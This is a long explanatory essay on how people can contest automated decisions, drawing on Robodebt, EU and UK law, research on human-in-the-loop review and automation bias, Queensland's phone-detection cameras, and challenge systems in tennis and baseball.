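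A bank has little reason to hide advice about recourse, meaning how to qualify for a loan, but it may prefer that customers not discover mistakes they could contest. Since many counterfactuals are true at once, the bank can choose those that suit it, which other philosophers have called "explanation hacking".

To catch data errors, Huang and Grote suggest showing Aisha her record and asking whether it is correct, which is simpler than giving her a better explanation. They say this guarantees that any input error will come to light, which is optimistic because people overlook mistakes in long forms. The check would probably work for a car loan, but it would not reveal a faulty formula.

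Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the result and was irrelevant to the work, which no counterfactual about the model could establish.

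Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. An applicant might have been refused even if she had been white, and even if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. With *k* yes-or-no characteristics that an employer must not consider, checking every combination takes 2ᵏ − 1 counterfactuals, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help choose them. The institution would have to limit the number of questions, because someone who asked enough could reconstruct the model or infer private information. The case worker would be expensive but is probably the more important half of the proposal. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people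 about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties, which made contesting more a joint effort than an exercise of individual self-determination.

### Four things to dispute

An error can enter at several points, and the person needs different evidence for each.

| Target | Question | Example | What the person needs to see |
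|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Is the record true and current? | A repaid car loan is still on file | Her own record |
| The measurement | Does the figure capture the fact that matters? | Yearly income stands in for fortnightly income | How the institution arrived at the figure |
| The application | Did the decider apply the norm correctly to these facts? | Software treats an amputee as having no foot problems | The criteria and the reasons |
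| The rule | Is the norm itself lawful and justified? | The bank's 40% limit | The policy or code, and its effect on other people |

Checking the data does not help a person with one of the other complaints. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital uses a model that rates him at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model has learned a sensible pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the hospital asked him to check his record, he would confirm that he is a vegan. His complaint is that diet is a poor measure of iron in his case, and he needs some medical knowledge to make it.

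Disputes about application are hardest when the norm is vague. If a benefit depends on "substantial" need, a borderline claimant may be unable to point to any error. Deferential review, which overturns only clear mistakes, can't help her, so she needs fresh review by someone with authority to decide what counts as substantial. Germany avoids part of the problem by allowing fully automated administrative decisions only where the authority has no discretion. In the United Kingdom, Ferrari Zumbini notes, a court may find that an agency unlawfully restricted its own discretion by applying a rigid program where the law requires it to consider each case.

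Someone who challenges the rule itself usually needs more information than their own file contains. Ferrari Zumbini argues that people must be able to contest the algorithm as well as the decision it produced. In September 2025, Spain's supreme court ruled that Civio, a non-profit organisation, was entitled to the source code of Bosco, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Few applicants could have read the code, but an organisation that can read it may find a fault that affects many of them.

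### What a working challenge needs

No country in Ferrari Zumbini's comparison exempts automated decisions from review by the courts, so nearly everyone has a formal right to challenge them. Using that right successfully takes more:

1. notice that there is a verdict and that a machine had a part in it;
2. grounds, meaning the reasons for the verdict and some idea of which objections count;
3. access to the evidence, including how the institution produced its figures;
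4. time to prepare an answer, preferably before the verdict takes effect;
5. a reviewer who is independent of whoever made or bought the system;
6. power for that reviewer to change the result;
7. correction of other cases that contain the same error.

A challenge can fail if any one of the first six is missing. If each were in place for 90% of the people who receive a wrong verdict, and the failures were independent, only about 53% (0.9⁶) would have all six. In practice the failures probably cluster, since someone who moves house often may miss the notice and also lack the old documents. More people would then have all six, but those who didn't would tend to be the people who were already worst off.

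Under French law, an authority that bases an administrative decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision, or a court will treat the decision as void. The person affected can then ask which data the authority used, how it weighted them and how much the algorithm contributed. China's data protection law lets people reject decisions made solely by automated means, but this right may achieve little in practice. Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had obtained information in court about a public authority's algorithm.

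The time a person needs to challenge a verdict depends on the evidence. A baseball player can challenge the call on a pitch within seconds because cameras have already recorded it, while a benefit claimant may have to write to employers that have since closed. Separately, an independent reviewer may fail to notice a mistake.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The department's software spread each total evenly over the period, compared the result with what the person had reported, and asked the person to account for any difference. If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the department used the averaged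 income to calculate a debt.

A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 in that fortnight. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

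Her income for the year is $20,000, and spread over 26 fortnights it comes to $769.

| Each of the 16 fortnights without work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $769 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $335 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $165 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $335 |

Over 16 fortnights the supposed overpayment adds up to about $5,354. Every figure in the calculation was correct. The mistake was to treat a yearly total as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight, when many patterns of work could produce the same total. Averaging is harmless for people with steady earnings, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year rarely have them.

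Averaging can also err in a person's favour. Someone who alternates all year between earning $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose $50 of benefit in each of the 13 fortnights with earnings, or $650 in total. Their average is $100 a fortnight, which does not reduce the benefit. If this person hid the earnings, averaging would not detect the overpayment. The department sent no letters about errors of this kind, so it acted only on errors that went against claimants.

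A mismatch between two records is a good reason to ask the person about it, but the scheme treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. It also counted silence against people, although they might not have replied because they were ill, had moved or had worked for an employer that had gone out of business. The people who found it hardest to get evidence were therefore the most likely to end up with a false debt.

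The program also gave people poor notice. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department's early letters were unclear and omitted the number of its dedicated helpline. Deanna Amato, who later sued the government, first learned of her alleged debt when it took her tax refund. The program did little more than division, so its method was easy to explain. A plain sentence saying that the department had assumed a steady income all year would have told many people what was wrong.

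Some people won, but their wins did not help others. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite the ruling, and the department kept averaging for more than two and a half years. In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income alone could not support her debt. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

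In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. The fault therefore lay in the method, which was unlawful, but the department invited people to dispute only their own figures.

The commission recommended that agencies using automated decisions give people a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language and publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also wanted the tribunal to publish early decisions that raise important points of law. These are good remedies for missing grounds, hidden evidence and uncorrected similar cases, but who must prove what is at least as important. If the department had had to establish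 each fortnight's earnings before demanding money, the woman in the example would have owed nothing, even if she had never opened the letter.

### The law in December 2026

European law gives people several rights against automated decisions, mainly in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the national version of Article 22.

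| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, and a way to contest | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, even if a human decides | An explanation | Formally in force, probably with little effect yet |
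| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platforms' decisions about content and accounts | A free complaint that the platform may not decide solely by automated means | In force |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a hearing for her view, human intervention, and a way to contest | In force since February 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

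The word "solely" left a loophole. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score, and a bank could say that its staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The person can then exercise her rights against the agency, which is the one that knows how the score was produced.

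The court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which procedure and principles had actually produced the result. A complex formula would not be enough. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the court described the main purpose of this right as enabling people to contest the decision. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

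The court also suggested that a company might satisfy the customer's right by telling her how different data would have changed the result. Aisha's bank could give her a true counterfactual of this kind without revealing the old car loan, so people should also use their separate GDPR right to see the data held about them.

In November 2025, as part of a wider package on digital law, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clearer when companies may automate decisions. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* forecasts agreement on the parts still under negotiation in the first half of 2027. Until then, the existing wording applies.

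Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions but entitles people only to an explanation, not to have the decision reconsidered. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes uses in welfare, credit, hiring and the courts. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

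It is hard to say when this right begins. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed much of the Act. The final text, from the Council of the EU (2026), delays the main rules for systems on the high-risk list, set out in Chapter III, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August.

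Article 86 formally applies, but it probably has little effect for now, for two reasons. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, and a transitional clause exempts systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, the clause covers every system now in use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise treats systems launched before December 2027 as free of the high-risk obligations unless someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that launches a scoring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

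The delay also affects notice. Stanciu (2025) describes a duty under Article 26 to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or supports a decision about them, but that duty is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Even if a court gave Article 86 immediate effect, many people would not know they had anything to ask about.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post by wholly automated means, but it must give reasons and accept complaints for at least six months. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide those complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The wording does not clearly require a person to read every complaint, and small companies are exempt. A user who loses can go to a certified independent body, but that body's decision does not bind the platform.

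The UK reform reverses the starting point of Article 22 by generally allowing companies and public bodies to make significant decisions by machine if they provide the safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. After a refusal, a person can demand much the same as before. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should stop an organisation from escaping the rules by having an employee click "approve". But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the protection could become stronger or weaker without a new Act.

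### Explanations in court

Metikoš and van Domselaar ask what these rights should provide when a court uses AI. Most AI systems used in courts only assist judges. Germany's OLGA sorts cases and finds information in thousands of files, Sweden's OxRec predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and judges in Rotterdam have tried a language model for drafting criminal verdicts. Metikoš and van Domselaar think the GDPR right does not cover such tools because a human makes the final decision. After the SCHUFA case, however, the right may apply, at least where a judge draws strongly on a risk score. Article 86 would cover many of these tools more clearly once it takes full effect.

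Some argue that an explanation in court should be specific to the litigant's case. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can explain only how it works in general. A litigant who asks how a system applied the benefit rules to her gets no answer if she is told only that a language model breaks text into small units and passes them through a neural network.

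The explanation should also be faithful, meaning it gives the real reasons for the output. Some philosophers think a plausible account is enough for a litigant to take part in the debate, much as a judge's stated reasons are enough. Metikoš and van Domselaar answer that an unfaithful explanation leaves the real error uncorrected, and one faulty program can affect thousands of litigants.

Requiring faithful explanations may reduce accuracy, because engineers can reliably explain a small, simple model, but a complex one is sometimes more accurate. A strict requirement could also exclude language models from courts altogether. Metikoš and van Domselaar would accept some loss of accuracy, partly because litigants who understand the system can correct its mistakes. Whether they are right depends on how many mistakes litigants catch. Suppose a simple model errs in 6% of cases and a complex one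 in 4%, and litigants catch a tenth of the complex model's errors, leaving 3.6% of cases wrong. The simple model then leaves fewer cases wrong only if litigants catch more than 40% of its errors. If they catch half, for example, 3% of cases remain wrong.

A company with lawyers and its own experts might manage that, but a benefit claimant without a lawyer probably would not. Metikoš and van Domselaar recognise this when they insist that courts plan for real litigants, who differ in money, time and knowledge. A court that gives up accuracy to make its system easier to contest should therefore pay for the help litigants without lawyers need.

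## The human in the loop: when a reviewer can correct a machine

Claimants without lawyers will miss many of a machine's mistakes, so an institution may pay someone else to look for them. Lawyers and engineers call that person a human in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the term as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. An engineer who retrains the system may influence its verdicts more, but is outside the loop by this definition because engineers do not deal with individual cases.

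Some reviewers have to approve every verdict before it takes effect, as the human arbitrator does with the AI arbitrator's drafts. This arrangement puts every wrong verdict before a person, but it takes the most reviewer time because the correct ones have to be reviewed too.

Checking a sample takes much less work than checking every verdict. If a machine gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error. But if the machine has issued 100,000 verdicts, the sample will include only about 5 of the 5,000 people it has wrongly judged. The rest benefit only if the agency traces the cause and reopens their cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overseers who correct single outputs from those who watch a system's performance over a longer period and have it retrained or redesigned, and argues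 that effective oversight often needs both.

Other reviewers look only at decisions that someone challenges, which is roughly what European law requires after many automated refusals. They spend no time on undisputed decisions, but they never see errors that nobody reports. If a tenth of the people wrongly judged complain, and the reviewer corrects 80% of their cases, 92% of the errors remain.

### Nine jobs for one person

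Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify what the person is supposed to achieve. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible jobs, and one person may have several at once.

| Job | What the person contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes a wrong, unsuitable or biased result | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions, because the patient refuses them |
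| Resilience | Takes over when the system fails | A pilot overrides a faulty autopilot |
| Justification | Gives reasons for the result | An official explains why a prisoner did not get parole |
| Dignity | Treats the person judged as more than a data record | A case worker listens to a claimant |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | A doctor makes the final decision on treatment |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | An official ticks a box |
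| Friction | Slows the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that might otherwise disappear | A profession insists that software only assist its members |
| Interface | Connects the system to its users | A clerk helps someone with an online form |

These jobs call for different tests. A reviewer who takes an hour over each case adds friction but does badly at almost every other job. A stand-in succeeds just by being present, which Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found is often enough to reassure onlookers. Dignity is harder to assess. Some people hold that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view more acceptable, that the person has to do something useful, such as listening to facts the system left out.

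A reviewer's jobs can also conflict. If a department asks a reviewer to correct errors, listen to claimants and clear 500 files a day, the reviewer will probably manage only to clear the files.

Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see that a machine is weak at something people do better, and conclude that adding a person will fix the problem. But automation changes the person's task. A nurse who used to assess patients now watches a screen for rare mistakes, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

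### The case against requiring oversight

The best-known critique of these requirements comes from Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

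1. Governments use algorithms that they would not trust alone, on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can tell the algorithm's wrong outputs from its right ones.
3. Research shows that overseers generally cannot do this.
4. The condition therefore gives little protection.
5. It nevertheless reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they ought to have fixed or abandoned.
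6. Therefore the requirement legitimises flawed algorithms instead of protecting people from them.

In support of the third premise, Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions make the opposite mistake and often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant. They also tend to treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations do not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

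Green also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. This argument is persuasive for a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, because nothing in the file may show that the score is wrong, but it is much less persuasive for a photograph of a driver who may be holding a phone. A person can be better than a camera system at judging the few pictures it selects, even if the system is better at sorting millions of them.

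The fifth premise depends on what an agency would otherwise have done. Even a weak reviewer is an improvement if the agency would have let the algorithm decide alone, but requiring human review may have made things worse if the agency would have improved the algorithm or kept people making the decisions. Green does not measure how often each happens, but he gives examples of agencies using the reviewer as a defence. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by saying it was only a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

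He finds a similar problem in the Wisconsin ruling that a risk score may inform a sentence but not determine it. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that brings back the court's original worry.

### What reviewers catch

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, may be weaker in real workplaces than Green's argument suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Thirteen studies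 are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason not to treat results from online workers as estimates of how a judge or nurse would behave.

Researchers also measure the bias in different ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, counts only cases in which someone's own estimate was correct but became wrong after incorrect AI advice. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. However, it divides these cases by all the assessments made with AI, so the rate will be low whenever the AI is seldom wrong. If an AI erred in 5% of cases and misled people in half of those, the reported rate would be 2.5%, even though the safeguard failed in half the cases where the AI was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. It also counted participants who changed their first answer to match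 wrong advice, and reported rates of 3.9% to 9.0%, depending on the group.

A much larger experiment shows which errors reviewers notice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

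Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. They were much better at checking a number against the table than at judging whether it was the right kind of number. Such a reviewer would notice a wrong date of birth on a benefits form, but might well miss that the form counted a kind of income the rules exclude. However, the result comes from only a few tables and from people who had read a short tutorial.

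Having to supply the correct figure made participants miss more errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in their statistical models. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a clear difference.

An accuracy of 68% is unimpressive here, because rejecting all seven figures without looking would have scored 57%. The high share of wrong figures also affects the finding that people with a low opinion of AI did better, since suspicion is useful when more than half of a machine's outputs are wrong. With a machine that errs once in a hundred cases, the same people might do more harm than good, because they also rejected more correct figures.

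Hiring and lending are closer to the decisions that worry lawmakers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants decided whom to hire or lend to after seeing recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

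According to an earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. They failed as a safeguard because they were as likely to disagree with a fair system as with an unfair one. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to refuse one woman a loan may look reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of refusals. Auditing a large sample of decisions therefore catches this kind of error better than approving them one at a time.

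The result also shows why the number of overrides is a bad measure of human oversight. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. Suppose a machine gets 5 verdicts in 100 wrong, and a reviewer reverses 10 of the 100 at random. On average, the reviewer corrects 0.5 wrong verdicts and reverses 9.5 right ones, so the number of errors rises from 5 to 14. Yet with 10 overrides, this reviewer looks more independent than one who reverses only the 5 wrong verdicts.

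### What a reviewer needs

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that reviewers can fail for reasons outside their control, so an institution that wants its errors corrected has to provide the right conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, which exhaustion can remove, and the motivation to do the job properly. Someone reviewing verdicts therefore needs information, time, competence, authority and freedom to disagree.

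The most useful information for a reviewer is what the machine did not have. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The staff also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the score did not use. A reviewer who sees only the machine's data can catch a misreading of that data but can't tell which facts are missing from it.

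Institutions can easily promise reviewers enough time and then cut it. Faas and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade badly. An institution that cannot give reviewers more time could at least direct them to cases like these, provided that it knows where its system is weak.

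The reviewer has to know the norm as well as the facts. That competence can fade once a machine does the routine work. A nurse who has spent five years approving software's assessments, for example, has had little practice at making her own. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is particularly necessary in ambiguous cases. But when a case is ambiguous because the norm is vague, as with borderline fouls, the reviewer may have no correct answer to restore.

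Reviewers' formal authority to override an algorithm is of little use if exercising it takes too much effort. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This discourages careless overrides, but tired reviewers will agree with the algorithm if disagreeing takes an hour and agreeing takes one click. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove this difference in effort. Managers must also avoid punishing disagreement indirectly, for example by ranking staff on how many files they close.

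Green, though sceptical, considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. This makes the review less deferential and closer to a fresh decision. It also takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for rare and serious decisions.

### A million drivers

How much a reviewer achieves also depends on how many wrong verdicts the machine produces. Suppose a camera system scans 1,000,000 drivers, of whom 0.5%, or 5,000, are using a phone. It flags 95% of the offenders and only 0.5% of everyone else:

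5,000 × 0.95 = 4,750 right flags

995,000 × 0.005 = 4,975 wrong flags

The system clears 99.5% of innocent drivers, but more than half of its flags are wrong because innocent drivers far outnumber guilty ones. Suppose a reviewer checks every flag and upholds all the correct ones.

| Wrong flags removed | Wrongful fines | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,975 | 51% |
| 10% | 4,478 | 49% |
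| 80% | 995 | 17% |
| 96% | 199 | 4% |

A reviewer who removes 10% of the wrong flags prevents almost 500 wrongful fines, but a driver who is fined is still nearly as likely to be innocent as before. If the reviewer removes 80%, about one fine in six is still wrongful. A reviewer would have to remove 99% of the wrong flags to bring the share of wrongful fines down to 1%. The last row shows the result if two reviewers each removed 80% of the wrong flags they saw. It assumes that their mistakes are independent, but a blurred picture that misleads one reviewer will often mislead the other. None of these reviewers can catch the 250 offenders the system never flagged.

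Similar arithmetic may explain why a fraud-detection system used by Michigan's unemployment agency remained unreliable even with human review. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no person took part, and 44% when one did. If the two groups of cases were alike and the reviewers kept every genuine fraud, they must have removed about 94% of the false accusations. Even with such effective review, almost half of the people still accused would have been innocent. The groups may well have differed, so the 94% is only an illustration.

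Queensland, Australia, uses cameras to detect phone and seatbelt offences. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the scheme's figures for 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | – |
| Reviewed by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
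| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

These figures count assessments rather than drivers, and the AI may assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. About 4% of the AI's flags ended in a fine. Some of the others may have been correct, since a flag can presumably fail for other reasons, such as an unreadable number plate. The reviewers plainly did not approve the AI's output automatically. The vendor's staff rejected about 95% of what they saw. Two people at the revenue office then looked at every remaining case, and about one in six did not lead to a fine.

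The scheme combines all three kinds of review. People approve each fine, the transport department audits the AI's results every week, and drivers can contest a fine in court. The people who approve the fines work for the company that owns the AI, which is a reason to have the other two reviews.

The figures still do not show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. If about 2.6 million flags deserved no fine and the reviewers together caught 99.9% of them, about 2,600 of the fines, or 2%, would be wrong. The weekly audits check whether the AI's results agree with human assessments, so they would miss a mistake that people and the AI both make. The state could measure the reviewers' accuracy directly by mixing photographs with known answers into their queue.

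Queensland's figures also weaken part of Green's argument, that officials who don't trust an algorithm without a significant number of overrides should improve it or stop using it. The scheme deliberately lets many doubtful pictures through to the vendor's staff while the AI's accuracy improves, yet the AI still spares people from looking at 98.7% of the assessments. A crude filter followed by careful reviewers can be a good design if the reviewers can see the answer in the picture, but it would be a bad design for predicting crimes.

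### Approval before use

Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone, or that governments should never use them. He proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard for high-stakes decisions, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that any planned human oversight works.
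2. The agency publishes the justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

The agency is not allowed to use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone has received a wrong verdict. It would also have forced the Arkansas officials to explain their home-care algorithm when they did not understand it.

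The proposal also has weaknesses. The agency that wants the algorithm writes the case for it, and few members of the public have the time or expertise to check that case. Testing before approval cannot show how reviewers will behave years later, when they may be bored and have more cases to review, so an agency would have to repeat the tests. The comparison should also include the present system, because if officials already make many mistakes, a long approval process allows those mistakes to continue.

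Queensland has had a weaker version of the first stage since September 2024, when a state policy began to require an ethical risk assessment for AI systems. The transport department's earlier privacy assessments of the cameras had touched on discrimination and accountability, but a year after the policy took effect, the auditor found that the department had not completed a full ethical assessment. By then the cameras had led to more than 100,000 fines. Green's proposal would have delayed the cameras, sparing some drivers wrongful fines but letting others go on using their phones at the wheel.

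## When the machine checks the human: tennis and baseball

Tennis and baseball have tried reversing the order used in Queensland, where a machine picks out drivers and people check its choices. In these sports, an official makes the call, the players decide which calls to dispute, and a camera system settles the dispute. Using a machine for the review removes a common worry about human oversight, that reviewers get tired or bored. But the system corrects only the mistakes that players challenge, and officials may call differently once they know that a machine can overrule them in public.

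### How a challenge works

Professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls in 2006. Up to nine line judges and a chair umpire made the calls without seeing the output of Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras. Major League Baseball adopted challenges in 2026. The umpire behind home plate still judges every pitch the batter lets go by. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls (pitches outside the strike zone) send him to first base.

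| | Tennis, from 2006 | Baseball, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge | Either player | The batter, pitcher or catcher |
| How many | Two or three per player in each set | Two per team in each game |
| Cost of a failed challenge | One challenge | One challenge |
| Cost of a successful one | None | None |
| How the result appears | The ball's path and landing spot on a stadium screen | An animated graphic on the scoreboard and the broadcast |

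A baseball team that starts an extra inning with no challenges left receives one more. According to *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the league's guide, players have about two seconds to challenge a call by tapping their cap or helmet, and nobody else may help them decide. The umpire refuses a challenge if a coach or teammate seems to have prompted it. The league also delays its public data on pitch locations so that nobody can tip players off. If the cameras failed to track the pitch, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge. Tracking failed on four of 88,534 pitches in a spring 2025 trial.

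Both sports use fresh review, so the official's call carries no weight once a player has challenged it. Baseball's older video review, which covers matters such as whether a runner reached base in time, is deferential, so a call stands unless the video is clear enough to overturn it. In 2026, officials let 367 of 1,294 such calls stand for this reason, according to the US news outlet KSL. Ball and strike calls lack this protection, and the Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto told reporters that umpires dislike losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch.

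Baseball could have let the machine call every pitch, and it tested that in the minor leagues. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches at the highest minor-league level, 60% preferred a challenge system, 24% human umpires alone and 16% full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%, according to *Inside Baseball*. One reason is that players generally did not want to lose "framing", the catcher's craft of receiving a pitch so that the umpire is more likely to call it a strike. Framing often works by getting the umpire to make a mistake, so keeping it means tolerating mistakes for a reason that would make no sense in a court.

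### Why tennis officials called more balls in

Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) could measure officials' mistakes with and without review. It used 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 from before review was introduced and 589 from after. The data did not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the players hit at least three more shots, the officials must have called it in.

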